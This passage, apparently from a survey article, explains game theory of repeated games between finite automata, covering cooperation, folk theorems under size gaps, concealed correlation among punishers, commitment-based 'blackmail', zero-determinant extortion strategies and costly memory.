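The effect also occurs when one or both players use a perceptron, a simple device that adds up weighted inputs and acts according to whether the sum passes a threshold. Perceptrons and automata can each carry out some strategies that the other cannot. In *Perceptron versus automaton*, Béal (2007) proves that when an automaton plays a perceptron, cooperation in almost all rounds is an equilibrium outcome if the machines' complexity is limited enough, even when the automaton has more than T states. Two perceptrons can also cooperate in most rounds if their complexity is low enough.

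### Other equilibria

Permanent defection is an equilibrium for automata of any size, so none of these theorems predicts that limited players will cooperate. If one player always defects, the other can do no better than to defect too. Volij points out that permanent defection remains an equilibrium even when the game never ends.

A long prisoner's dilemma that satisfies Neyman's conditions has many equilibria, and some are very unequal. One gives the smaller player an average payoff close to 1 and the larger player close to 3.67, and another gives the reverse. The theorems do not show how the players would settle on one.

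Simulations of evolving populations give different results. In *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar finds that defectors eventually exploit cooperators and eliminate cooperation, although partial cooperation can last a long time before that. He attributes the success of cooperation in Robert Axelrod's simulation to the restricted set of strategies it allowed. In *Finite automata play repeated prisoners dilemma with information*, by contrast, a genetic algorithm starts with a population of automata that mostly defect and ends with cooperation. That cooperation breaks down when the algorithm penalizes large machines.

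The tit-for-tat equilibrium requires very little coordination, while the business-card equilibrium requires much more. With tit-for-tat, the players don't have to know the exact number of rounds, as long as neither can count that far. With business cards, both players must adopt the same card length, loop length and read-back before the game starts, and they must know each other's limit to within about 2%.

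*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* criticizes such constructions for "exhausting" the machine with a pattern so complex that it collapses under noise. In the 10,000-round example, suppose each player makes an average of one error per 10,000 rounds. The first error then comes, on average, after about 43% of the game, and both automata defect from then on. The average payoff falls from 2.99 to about 1.9. A more forgiving punishment might tolerate some errors, but it would need more states and would still have to keep defection unprofitable.

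Letting automata randomize during play makes the zero-sum theory trivial, but it seems to affect the results for the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma less. Neyman expects his equilibria to still exist with such randomization under the same size limits. Punishing a player then takes only a small fixed number of states, so the theorems need to limit the size of only one of the two automata.

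## How a size gap changes which agreements can be enforced

When a game has no last round, a player always has time to punish a defection, so players can sustain cooperation whether or not their automata are limited. But a gap in size changes how severely each player can punish the other, and therefore the worst terms each will accept.

### Agreements and threats

A pair of average payoffs is feasible if the players can reach it by combining outcomes of the stage game in some proportion. By the folk theorem, the equilibrium payoffs of an infinitely repeated game between unrestricted players are exactly the feasible pairs that give each player at least its payoff floor. Folk theorems differ in the kind of equilibrium they use and how they add up payoffs, but *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (2020) notes that they all rest on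 roughly these two conditions.

No equilibrium can give a player less than its floor, because the player could switch to a strategy that guarantees the floor. To reach a feasible pair of payoffs above both floors, the players agree on a cycle of actions, and if one of them departs from it, the other holds that player to its floor forever. The gain from departing lasts only a few rounds, so it doesn't affect the long-run average.

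When the players are automata, the cycle and the punishment both take up states. The following game shows how they fit together, with player 1's payoff first:

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | −1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Player 1: tails** | 1, 2 | −1, 1 |

Player 1 has the payoffs of matching pennies and wants the coins to differ. Player 2 earns one more by showing heads than by showing tails, whatever player 1 does.

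Suppose both players have 10,000 states and agree on a cycle of three rounds. Player 2 shows heads throughout, while player 1 shows heads once and then tails twice. Player 1 averages 1/3 and player 2 averages 5/3.

Player 1's machine needs four states, three for the cycle and one that shows heads forever if player 2 ever shows tails, which limits player 2 to 1 point per round from then on. Player 2's machine has three states for the cycle and a ring of 9,997 random coins, which it starts to play if player 1 ever shows the wrong coin. Player 1 could gain 2 points by showing tails in the first round, but would then average at most about 0.06 per round against the ring, by the earlier bound for machines of equal size.

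Player 2 can draw the ring at random without changing its payoff, because it never plays the ring while player 1 keeps to the agreement.

How far the ring can lower player 1's payoff is determined by a zero-sum game in which player 2's only aim is to lower that payoff. A second zero-sum game, with the roles reversed, determines the lowest payoff player 2 can be held to. The theorems about prediction apply to both games, so they also determine which agreements are possible.

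### The equilibrium payoffs at each size

If the logarithm of the larger size is small compared with the smaller size, neither player can predict the other, and each player's floor is the value of the corresponding zero-sum game. Ben-Porath concludes that the players' equilibrium payoffs converge to those of unrestricted players. For example, in the limit, a player 2 with k^10 states can enforce the same agreements as one with k states.

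In the game above, player 1's floor is then 0, as in matching pennies. Player 2's floor is 1, because it can guarantee 1 by always showing heads, and player 1 can hold it to 1 by doing the same.

Neyman and Spencer give the version for an exponential gap. Once player 2 has enough states to predict player 1 in every game with the given numbers of actions, player 1's floor is its pure maxmin. Player 2's floor is its pure minmax,

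min over i of max over j of g₂(i, j),

where g₂ is player 2's payoff. This is at least as high as its old floor, because player 2 now knows each action that player 1 uses to punish it.

In the example, player 1's floor falls from 0 to −1. Player 2's floor stays at 1 because player 1's best punishment, showing heads forever, was already predictable. In the following grid of feasible payoffs, a filled circle marks an equilibrium payoff both when the automata are comparable in size and when the gap is exponential, an open circle marks one that is an equilibrium payoff only when the gap is exponential, and a cross marks a payoff below player 2's floor.

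| Player 2's average | Player 1: −1 | Player 1: −0.5 | Player 1: 0 | Player 1: 0.5 | Player 1: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | | | | | ● |
| 1.75 | | | | ● | ● |
| 1.5 | | | ● | ● | ● |
| 1.25 | | ○ | ● | ● | ● |
| 1 | ○ | ○ | ● | ● | ● |
| 0.75 | | × | × | × | × |
| 0.5 | | | × | × | × |
| 0.25 | | | | × | × |
| 0 | | | | | × |

When the automata are comparable in size, the set is the four-sided region with corners (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 1.5). The exponential gap in size extends it to the triangle with corners (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 2).

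At the new corner (−1, 1), both players show heads forever. Suppose player 1 has ten states. Player 2 shows heads until player 1 first shows tails, then starts the 6-million-state machine that beats every ten-state automaton. Any machine player 1 can use averages −1 in the long run, so always showing heads is a best reply. Player 2 can't do better than 1 against constant heads, so neither player has a reason to change machines. If the players had comparable sizes, this agreement would fail, because player 1 could switch to a machine that cycles through a randomly chosen sequence of heads and tails and average nearly 0.

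Player 2's best equilibrium payoff is 2 with or without the new equilibria, none of which gives it more than 1.5. At the corner (−1, 1), both players do worse than in the stage game's only equilibrium, where player 1 shows tails and player 2 shows heads. Punishing player 1 also lowers player 2's own payoff, since it gets 1 by matching tails when it could get 2 by showing heads. The threat still holds because both players commit to their machines before the first round, so player 2 cannot reconsider after player 1 departs from the agreement.

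### When the floors move

The floor of player 1, the smaller player, falls only if player 1 needs to randomize to defend itself. Player 2's floor rises only if player 1 needs to randomize to punish player 2.

In the prisoner's dilemma, constant defection is both a player's best defence and the harshest punishment it can impose. The lowest payoff to which either player can be held is therefore 1, the payoff from mutual defection, whatever the sizes of the two automata. Every feasible pair of payoffs that gives both players at least 1, including the pair from mutual cooperation, remains an equilibrium payoff in the limit, and one state that defects forever is enough to enforce it.

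In the next game, player 1 has to randomize only in order to punish:

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 2, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Player 1: tails** | 1, −1 | 0, 1 |

Player 1 can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by always showing heads, and player 2 can hold player 1 to 1 by always showing tails, so player 1's floor is 1 whatever the sizes of the automata. Player 2 wants the coins to match. An unpredictable player 1 can hold player 2 to 0, but a player 2 that predicts every coin always gets 1, its highest payoff. When player 2 is exponentially larger, the coins must therefore match in nearly every round of any equilibrium, and the set of equilibrium payoffs shrinks to the line from (1, 1) to (2, 1). Players of comparable size can also agree on (1.5, 0), for example by both showing heads in half the rounds and mismatching in the other half.

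An exponential gap can thus make some agreements possible and others impossible. For sizes in between, Neyman and Spencer state the same folk theorem using the floors that the two zero-sum games approach at a given size exponent θ, if those limits exist. In the first game, if player 2 has 2^(k/2) states, player 1's floor is known only to lie between −0.78 and 0, so the left edge of the set is equally uncertain.

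If the game has a last round, the floors also depend on its length. In a game of at most k rounds, player 1 can use a separate coin flip for each round, so its floor in the first game stays at 0 however large player 2 is. Neyman conjectures that as games get longer, the equilibrium payoffs still converge to the usual folk-theorem set if player 1 can earn more than its floor and k is at least a fixed fraction of the number of rounds but subexponential in it. Neyman and Spencer point out that their theorem cannot settle such games because it does not measure how long player 2 takes to start predicting.

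### If states cost something

Most of the states in these machines are idle. In the three-round agreement, player 2 keeps 9,997 states for a punishment that it never carries out. If each state lowered its owner's payoff even slightly, player 2 would do better to delete those states, and nothing would then deter player 1 from breaking the agreement.

Dilip Abreu and Ariel Rubinstein studied players who care first about their payoff and then about using an automaton with fewer states. They found that the equilibrium payoffs are only part of the usual folk-theorem set, as Hernández and Solan (2014) recall in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*. Hernández and Solan prove that the equilibrium payoffs make up the full set if memory is costly but players can choose their automata at random.

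An earlier version, *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (2010), shows how randomness helps enforce agreements. Player 1 picks one of many automata at random, each of which restarts and punishes when it detects a departure from the agreed play. Player 2 might build a machine that escapes detection by some of these automata, but it needs different states for each one, so a machine of limited size can escape only a limited number of them.

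### Three players and hidden coordination

With three or more players, a player's floor also depends on how well the others can coordinate. *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* (Bavly and Peretz, 2019) illustrates this with a three-person version of matching pennies. Each player shows heads or tails. Player 3 loses 1 if all three coins match, and otherwise gets 0.

Suppose players 1 and 2 want to punish player 3. If they toss separate fair coins, both match player 3's coin with probability 1/4, so player 3 averages −1/4. They can't do better with independent choices. If they show heads with probabilities p and q, player 3 loses with probability pq if player 3 shows heads and (1 − p)(1 − q) if player 3 shows tails, and at least one of these is no more than 1/4.

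If the punishers instead share a single coin toss that player 3 cannot see, their actions always match and player 3's average payoff is −1/2. The mutual information between their actions is then 1 bit per round.

Unrestricted players cannot achieve this by playing the repeated game. The punishers, players 1 and 2, can link their later actions only through the history of play, which player 3 has also seen. Given that history, the punishers' next actions are independent, so player 3's floor stays at −1/4. A bounded player 3, however, may have forgotten part of the history that the punishers still remember.

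For this reason, Ben-Porath's theorem only bounds the set of equilibrium payoffs when there are more than two players. If all sizes are comparable, every feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player at least its floor against independent punishers is an equilibrium payoff in the limit. No equilibrium gives a player less, in the limit, than its floor against punishers who share their randomness. Whether payoffs between these two floors can be sustained in equilibrium depends on the players' relative sizes.

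Neyman gives a game in which an agreement falls into this gap. Player 1 chooses top or bottom, player 2 chooses left or right, and player 3 chooses W or E. The payoffs are listed in the order of the players:

| Players 1 and 2 | Player 3: W | Player 3: E |
|---|---|---|
| top, left | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 8 |
| top, right | 8, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 8 |
| bottom, left | 0, 0, 8 | 0, 8, 4 |
| bottom, right | 0, 0, 8 | 0, 0, 0 |

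If the players alternate between (8, 0, 4) and (0, 8, 4), each averages 4. But players 1 and 2 cannot hold player 3 below 5 by acting independently, so player 3 would refuse. If players 1 and 2 secretly coordinate, switching at random between top-left and bottom-right, player 3 averages 4 from either action. The agreement is then enforceable in the limit, which Neyman shows is the case if all three sizes are comparable in Ben-Porath's sense and the logarithm of the larger punisher's size is much greater than the logarithm of player 3's size.

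### How larger automata hide their coordination

In the simplest case, both punishers are sufficiently larger than player 3 and can follow a fixed list of joint actions that player 3 has too few states to learn. For example, suppose players 1 and 2 in three-person matching pennies both play from the same list of 200,000 coin flips, as in the earlier example. More than 99% of such lists hold every 100-state automaton of player 3 to a payoff of at most −0.45.

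Neyman also covers the case where one punisher is smaller than player 3 and the other much larger:

1. The smaller punisher draws a sequence of N actions at random and repeats it forever, which takes N states.
2. The larger punisher records the sequence during the first N rounds.
3. It then plays its own sequence of N actions, which it correlates with the recorded one, in step with the smaller punisher.

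Player 3 and the larger punisher have seen the same N actions, but only the punisher can retain them when N is much larger than the logarithm of Player 3's size and much smaller than the logarithm of the punisher's size.

Suppose N is 1,000 and player 3 has a million states, or about 20 bits of memory. The smaller punisher needs 1,000 states. The larger one needs about 10^304, because it needs separate states for each of the 2^1000 possible sequences. After the recording phase, both punishers show the same coin in every round. Player 3 can avoid their coin in at most about 58% of rounds, by the earlier limit on the match rate, so its average payoff is at most −0.42.

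Here the larger punisher coordinates its own actions with those of the smaller one. In *Online Concealed Correlation and Bounded Rationality*, Neyman and Bavly (2014) show that strong players can also coordinate the actions of weak players with one another and hide the correlation from an opponent of intermediate strength, even though every player observes every action. The same result leads to a folk theorem for a class of games in which a mechanism designer sends public signals to bounded players. They apply the result to both finite automata and bounded recall.

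### When the target remembers more

Bavly and Peretz study the case where the target has the most memory, mainly under bounded recall. Players 1 and 2 remember at most k rounds, and player 3 remembers at most m.

The punishers choose their strategies independently, so any later link between their actions must come from the last k rounds. In three-person matching pennies a round has eight possible outcomes, or 3 bits, so k rounds contain at most 3k bits. Bavly and Peretz count this memory once for each punisher and spread it over a block of about m rounds. The punishers' actions can therefore share at most about 6k/m bits per round. In this game their theorem keeps player 3's floor at or above

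−1/4 − 2√(2.08 k/m),

apart from an error that vanishes as all the recall lengths grow. If player 3 remembers 1,000 times as many rounds as the punishers, its floor is at least −0.34, and with 10,000 times as many it is at least −0.28. At 100 times the formula gives −0.54, which is no use, since even perfect coordination cannot push player 3 below −0.5 by sharing coins alone.

The proof is difficult because player 3 must use its better memory, but the punishers observe its actions and might use them as a signal to coordinate. Before play, player 3 therefore draws a long series of strategies at random, one for each block, from a distribution that does well however the punishers' memories relate to their strategies. It then repeats this series during play.

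For bounded recall, player 3's floor in this game depends on its relative memory as follows:

| Player 3's recall compared with the punishers' | Player 3's floor in the limit |
|---|---|
| Shorter by at least a certain constant factor, but not exponentially shorter | −1/2 |
| Equal | Between −1/2 and −1/4; exact value unknown |
| Longer by more than any constant factor, but not exponentially longer | −1/4 |
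| Exponentially longer | 0 |

The first row follows from a result by Neyman, and the others come from Bavly and Peretz and the work they build on. In the last row, player 3 predicts both punishers and always avoids a match.

The equal case is hard because player 3 can use its own actions to store information. Two punishers with recall k can play a nearly random sequence of matching coins that repeats only every 2k rounds. An observer who remembers fewer than 2k of their actions never sees the repetition and can't predict the next coin. But player 3 also remembers its own actions, so it can choose them to encode what it saw earlier. Doing so may lower its payoff in the current round, and the punishers can read the encoded information too.

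Remembering a constant factor more rounds than the punishers isn't always enough to protect player 3. Bavly and Peretz cite a 2013 theorem by Peretz that applies to any three-player game and any fixed multiple by which player 3's memory exceeds the punishers'. Adding enough copies of one of player 1's actions to the game brings player 3's floor close to what it would be against fully coordinated punishers.

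The same bound holds for automata if the logarithms of their sizes replace the recall lengths. Player 3 can therefore guarantee itself about −1/4 if its size grows faster than every fixed power of the punishers' size. For the formula to give −0.34, player 3 would need about s^1000 states against punishers with s states each.

### Pairs of equal automata

In these results the punishers choose their machines independently. Gossner and colleagues instead let two punishers, each with m states, draw their machines jointly and in secret before play, which makes the pair much harder to predict.

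An m-state automaton that ignores its opponent repeats itself within m rounds. Two automata that react to each other can produce sequences of length proportional to m log m that look like independent draws from almost any joint distribution. In the construction that shows this, each automaton usually steps through a long prepared sequence, but certain actions by the other make it jump elsewhere. The automata have enough transitions for a number of jumps proportional to m, and each jump begins a stretch of about log m rounds.

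As a result, the pair can hold player 3 to −1/2 in three-person matching pennies as long as the logarithm of player 3's size is small compared with m log m. This condition allows player 3 to have 2^m states, or even 1,000^m. By contrast, in ordinary matching pennies, about 2^m states are enough to predict a single m-state opponent almost perfectly.

If the punishers drew their machines independently instead of jointly, a player 3 with 2^m states could secure at least about −1/4, by Bavly and Peretz's theorem. A secret agreement between the punishers before the first round can therefore double player 3's loss without making their machines any larger.

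Player 3 escapes punishment once it has somewhat more than m^(6m) states and the game is long enough. It treats the two punishers as one automaton with m² states and guesses sequences of replies at random until one works, much as in Neyman's construction for two players. From then on it avoids a match in every round, and its average payoff rises to 0.

Gossner and colleagues show that if player 3's size n is small compared with m, the two punishers can use one fixed pair of machines to hold player 3 to nearly −1/2 in games of at least m log m rounds, even if player 3 knows both machines. The punishers need more states if they both play a fixed list without reacting to each other, because n log n must then be small compared with m.

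## When the simpler player comes out ahead

The folk theorems describe which agreements the players can enforce, but they do not predict which one the players will reach. In the prisoner's dilemma, the most one-sided agreements give either player about 3.67 points per round and the other 1. In some models, a player with no limit on its strategies is worse placed to get the outcome it wants than a simpler player, because the simpler player commits itself to a machine and leaves the other to adapt.

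### Committing to a machine

In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (1989), Gilboa and Samet examine an infinitely repeated game in which player 1 may use only connected finite automata and player 2 may use any strategy. An automaton is connected, or strongly connected, if the opponent's moves can take it from any state to any other. Tit-for-tat is connected, but permanent retaliation is not, because no move by the opponent can return it from defection to cooperation.

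In a paper subtitled "The Tyranny of the Weak", Gilboa and Samet prove that player 2 has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other against every automaton player 1 might use. If player 1 expects player 2 to use this strategy, it can pick the automaton whose best reply suits player 1. Gilboa and Samet call this "blackmail".

For example, suppose player 1 uses this machine in the prisoner's dilemma:

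| State | Action | Next state if player 2 cooperates | Next state if player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (initial) | defect | Y | X |
| Y | defect | Z | X |
| Z | cooperate | Y | X |

Player 2 can lead this machine around only four basic cycles, and every long-run average is a mixture of them:

| Player 2's behaviour | Player 2's average | Player 1's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1.5 | 3.5 |
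| Cooperates in X and Y, defects in Z | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates in X, defects in Y | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Player 2 does best by always cooperating, even though player 1 defects every other round. If player 1 has more states, it can use a longer cycle and a longer penalty to push its own average payoff towards 3.67 and leave player 2 with little more than 1.

If player 1 instead knew that player 2 would always use tit-for-tat, it could do no better than cooperate, and both would average 3. A two-state machine that never adapts can therefore earn twice as much as an unlimited player who always finds the best reply.

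### How player 2 learns the machine

Player 2 can learn player 1's automaton during play, in stages. In stage n, player 2 assumes the automaton has at most n states and lists every such automaton, together with every state it might now be in. Whenever two entries on the list would respond differently to some sequence of moves, player 2 plays that sequence and crosses out the entries that the response contradicts. After finitely many tests, all remaining entries behave alike from that point on. Player 2 then works out a best reply to them and plays it for a very long time before beginning stage n + 1.

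Once n reaches the automaton's true size, every best reply is correct. Player 2 can also make the tests so rare that they don't affect its long-run average payoff.

Player 1's automaton has to be connected because otherwise a move that tests it might permanently lower the payoff player 2 can get. Suppose player 1 uses either permanent retaliation or a machine that cooperates in round 1, then cooperates forever if player 2 defected in that round and defects forever otherwise. Player 2 can average 3 against permanent retaliation only by cooperating in round 1, and 4 against the other machine only by defecting in round 1, so no strategy is best against both.

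Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, call such strategies "vengeful". They still allow these strategies, but give player 2 a grace period and compare its strategy only with others that make the same moves during that period. By this weaker standard, player 2 has a strategy that is eventually optimal against every finite automaton.

Learning can take a long time. In one of Fortnow and Whang's examples, the automaton defects until player 2 has played a particular code word, and then cooperates for as long as player 2 defects. With 21 states the word has 20 moves. Whatever strategy player 2 uses, there is some word that it will not play within the first million or so rounds, and until it does, it earns at most 1 per round. (A player 1 that wants to blackmail player 2 has no reason to hide the best reply like this.)

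Blackmail is impossible in a zero-sum game, because player 2's best reply is always the worst one for player 1. Gilboa and Samet show that player 2 can drive player 1's long-run average payoff down to the pure maxmin, even if player 1 may use automata that are not connected. In matching pennies, if player 2 predicts player 1's next coin, it wins the same amount whichever side the coin shows, so player 1 cannot reward or punish earlier moves. Fortnow and Whang find a strategy for this game that needs only a polynomial number of rounds.

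### Extortion with one round of memory

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson found that a player who remembers only the previous round can exploit an opponent, however much memory the opponent has. This player cooperates with a probability that depends on the last outcome, so it uses internal randomness.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 3, whatever the other does. If player 1 cooperates in a share x of the rounds and player 2 in a share y, their averages are

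player 1: 1 + 3y − x,  player 2: 1 + 3x − y.

Suppose player 1 cooperates with probability 0.6 if player 2 cooperated in the previous round, and defects if player 2 defected. If x and y are the long-run fractions of rounds in which players 1 and 2 cooperate, then x = 0.6y, so player 1 averages 1 + 2.4y and player 2 averages 1 + 0.8y. Player 1's gain over mutual defection is always three times player 2's. Player 2 maximizes its payoff by always cooperating. Player 2 then averages 1.8 and player 1 averages 3.4.

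Other probabilities give other divisions:

| Probability of cooperating after cooperation | Player 1's average if player 2 always cooperates | Player 2's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.4 | 3.6 | 1.2 |

At a probability of 1/3, player 2 gains nothing by cooperating. Player 1 can therefore approach 3.67, the same limit as with a deterministic machine.

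*Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) describes the general result that player 1, with suitable probabilities, can enforce a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs against any opponent. Press and Dyson called these strategies zero-determinant because certain determinants vanish in their proof.

There is also a way to see this without determinants. Let p(o) be the probability that player 1 cooperates after outcome o, and let c(o) be 1 if player 1 cooperated in that outcome and 0 if it defected. Over a long game, player 1's share of cooperative moves is the same whether we count from round 1 or round 2, so p(o) − c(o) averages zero. Suppose player 1 chooses its probabilities so that, for every outcome,

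p(o) − c(o) = α g₁(o) + β g₂(o) + γ,

where g₁ and g₂ are the players' payoffs. Taking averages on both sides gives

α × (player 1's average) + β × (player 2's average) + γ = 0.

In the example α = 0.1, β = −0.3 and γ = 0.2. Player 2's strategy does not enter the argument at all.

### Why longer memory does not help here

Press and Dyson also showed that, against a one-round strategy, player 2 can do as well with a one-round strategy of its own as with a longer memory. A strategy that uses the whole record of the game can be replaced by a one-round strategy that cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of a round as often as the original did. Player 1's move depends only on the last outcome and a fresh random draw, so each outcome follows any given outcome as often as before, and the long-run averages are the same.

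This doesn't contradict the theorems about prediction, which exclude internal randomness. An opponent of any size can learn the probability 0.6, but it cannot predict the next draw. Predicting it would help little anyway, because defection is the better move in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma whatever player 1 does, and player 2 cooperates only to influence later rounds.

The result also requires player 1's one-round strategy to be fixed. In matching pennies, suppose player 1 decides before play, with equal probability, whether to show heads 60% or 40% of the time. If player 2 keeps a long record of play, it finds out which and wins 60% of the rounds. If it remembers only one round, the best it can do is copy player 1's last coin, which wins 52%.

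The result also does not extend to every automaton with internal randomness. A one-round strategy bases its next move only on the last round, which its opponent has seen, whereas a more complex machine may have a state that its opponent cannot see. Fortnow and Whang prove that, even in matching pennies, there is a randomizing automaton against which no strategy is optimal.

### Extortion among players who adapt

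Extortion works well when the extortioner keeps its strategy fixed and the opponent adjusts. If player 2 refuses to cooperate, it loses 0.8 points per round and player 1 loses 2.4. Player 2 gains from refusing only if this leads player 1 to change its strategy.

Extortioners also do badly against each other. With the probability of 0.6, each would cooperate only 0.6 times as often as the other, so cooperation dies out and both average 1. Hilbe and colleagues study populations in which successful strategies spread. In a large population of these extortioners, a newcomer that always cooperates earns 1.8. The extortioners rarely meet it and mostly earn 1 against each other, so extortion is unstable. In a population of two, the extortioner always meets the newcomer and earns more, so extortion can persist.

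Hilbe and colleagues nevertheless find that extortion helps cooperation emerge. Extortioners earn as much as unconditional defectors and can replace them by chance. Cooperative strategies can then spread because extortioners, unlike defectors, reward cooperation. Removing extortionate strategies from the simulations lowered average payoffs at every population size.

The strategies that succeed in large populations are generous ones, which Hilbe and colleagues call compliant. One example always cooperates after the opponent cooperates, and cooperates with probability 0.4 after the opponent defects. Against any opponent, a player using this strategy falls short of 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, by three times as much as the opponent does. Two such players cooperate fully with each other. In a tournament run by Stewart and Plotkin, a compliant strategy scored higher than tit-for-tat,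 unconditional defection and an extortionate strategy.

*The Art of War* cites Adami and Hintze's finding that zero-determinant strategies are generally unstable in evolving populations but can be effective if players can identify their opponents. An extortioner could then cooperate with other extortioners and exploit everyone else.

In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs. The extortionate program earned more than the generous one when the game was long enough and the participants knew that their opponent was a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them.

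Results from any one set of opponents are hard to generalize. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) analysed 195 strategies in thousands of computer tournaments and found none that performs well across diverse settings.

### When every state has a cost

So far, players could add states up to a limit without penalty. Rubinstein instead assumes that players compare average payoffs first and, if these are equal, prefer the machine with fewer states. This rules out tit-for-tat against itself, and likewise permanent retaliation, because play never reaches the state that defects, so each player would delete it.

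Rubinstein also requires each machine to remain optimal in every round, so that a player never wants to replace it during the game. A machine then keeps only states that it uses repeatedly, and it can punish only with states that it also needs for normal play.

Taking turns meets this condition. Each player uses a two-state machine that alternates between defecting and cooperating, with one player starting by defecting and the other by cooperating. After defecting, the machine switches to cooperating only if the other player cooperated. After cooperating, it always switches back to defecting. Both players average a payoff of 2, and neither can do better with a larger machine or as well with a smaller one.

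In any such equilibrium, both players must change their actions at the same time. If player 1 took the same action in two successive rounds while player 2 changed its action, player 1 could merge the two states and use player 2's change as the signal to move on. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cycle can contain mutual cooperation and mutual defection, or rounds in which exactly one player cooperates, but not both kinds.

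Rubinstein then rules out mutual cooperation altogether. If a player defects in a cooperative round, the other machine can respond only by jumping to another point in the cycle, and he proves that such jumps can't deter every profitable defection. The remaining equilibrium payoffs are (1, 1) and the points strictly between (1, 3) and (3, 1) that the players can reach by taking turns.

Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, require the machines to be optimal only at the start. Cooperation is then possible if the players use their punishment once at the beginning. For example, each machine can have these two states:

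| State | Action | Next state if the other player cooperates | Next state if the other player defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (initial) | defect | X | Y |
| Y | cooperate | Y | X |

Both players defect in round 1 and cooperate from then on, so each averages 3. Against this machine, a one-state machine that always cooperates earns 0 and one that always defects earns 2.5, so neither player can use fewer states without earning less. After round 1, however, each would like to delete state X, so Rubinstein's stricter condition excludes this equilibrium.

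In symmetric games with two actions per player, Rubinstein and Abreu find that all equilibrium payoffs lie on one of the two diagonals of the payoff matrix. In the prisoner's dilemma, these are the lines from (1, 1) to (3, 3) and from (1, 3) to (3, 1). The blackmail outcome of 3.5 and 1.5 lies on neither line. Player 2 would have to maintain a threat to keep player 1 from defecting in every round, but an automaton that always cooperates needs only one state.

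The two machines also have the same number of states in every such equilibrium. A best reply to a machine with m states never needs more than m states, so neither player gains by using a larger machine than its opponent's.

### Hiding the machine

These results assume that players do not randomize over machines and that a player would add any number of states for even a tiny gain in payoff. Hernández and Solan drop both assumptions in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*. Players may choose their machines at random, and a player's utility is its average payoff minus c for each state in its machine. As c goes to zero, every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player more than its pure minmax is an equilibrium payoff, as long as the set of such pairs has a non-empty interior.

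In Hernández and Solan's example for the prisoner's dilemma, player 1 averages 7/6 per round and player 2 averages 19/6. The players repeat a six-round cycle: one round of mutual defection, two of mutual cooperation and three in which only player 2 defects. Before the cycle begins, they defect for k³ rounds and then alternate between blocks of cooperation and defection, which Hernández and Solan call babbling.

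Each player randomly chooses which states from the babbling phase to reuse in the cycle. Some of these states allow a departure from the agreement without punishment, so the other player could profit if it knew which ones. A wrong guess restarts the k³ rounds of punishment, and getting through them takes about k³ extra states.

With k = 400, each machine has about 64.3 million states. The equilibrium holds if the penalty per state is between about 4.7 × 10^−10 and 6.5 × 10^−10 points per round, which lowers each player's payoff by 0.03 to 0.04 points per round. A smaller penalty might make it worthwhile to build a machine large enough to search for the reused states, and a larger one might lead a player to prefer a much smaller machine.

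### Costly states in zero-sum games

An earlier version of *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* left open whether a zero-sum game has only one equilibrium payoff when memory is costly. The earlier limits on prediction answer this question by implying that, as the cost of a state goes to zero, the average payoff in any equilibrium tends to the value of the stage game.

In matching pennies, for example, switching to a one-state machine lowers a player's winnings by at most 2 points per round. If c points are deducted per round for each state a player uses, no player uses more than 2/c + 1 states in equilibrium. For c = 10^−9, this limit is about 2 billion states.

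Player 1 can protect itself against any machine of this size with a ring of a million states that repeats a randomly chosen sequence of heads and tails. The states reduce its payoff by 0.001, and the limit on the match rate keeps its further loss to at most 0.007 per round. Player 2 can do the same, so the average payoff in equilibrium is within 0.008 of zero. As c, the deduction per state, falls, the largest machine a player can justify using grows in proportion to 1/c. The number of states needed for protection grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of 1/c, so the total deduction for them goes to zero.

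The same argument works if player 2's states are cheaper than player 1's, unless they are exponentially cheaper, so a moderate cost advantage helps as little as a moderate size advantage.

### When extra states help or hurt

Extra states that carry no penalty cannot hurt a player whose opponent's strategy is fixed, because the player can leave them unused. They can hurt only if the opponent changes its strategy in response. In a zero-sum game, the opponent already does as much harm as it can, so a higher limit on states is never a disadvantage. In the prisoner's dilemma, player 1 may choose a harsher machine because it knows that player 2 can find the best reply. In a game of known length, cooperation may fail because both players can count to the last round.

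Extra states help most in a conflict where the opponent cannot randomize during play. Even then, an automaton needs exponentially more states than its opponent to predict the opponent's moves almost perfectly. If the opponent can randomize afresh in every round, extra states may not help at all.

When states have a cost, deleting idle ones can remove the threats that made cooperation possible and leave both players with less.

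The smaller player's advantage in Gilboa and Samet's model comes from commitment. An unlimited player could also average 3.5 with the same three-state machine if it kept to that machine while its opponent adapted.

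## The difficulty of finding a best reply to an automaton

In Gilboa and Samet's model, the smaller player gains from committing to a machine only because player 2 finds the best reply to it. The number of states player 2 needs to carry out that reply does not indicate how hard the reply is to find. Nachbar and Zame, in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, observe that every automaton has a best reply that is also an automaton, but that there may be no automaton that can compute these replies. A Turing machine, the standard model of a computer with unlimited memory, can always compute them.

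### One known automaton

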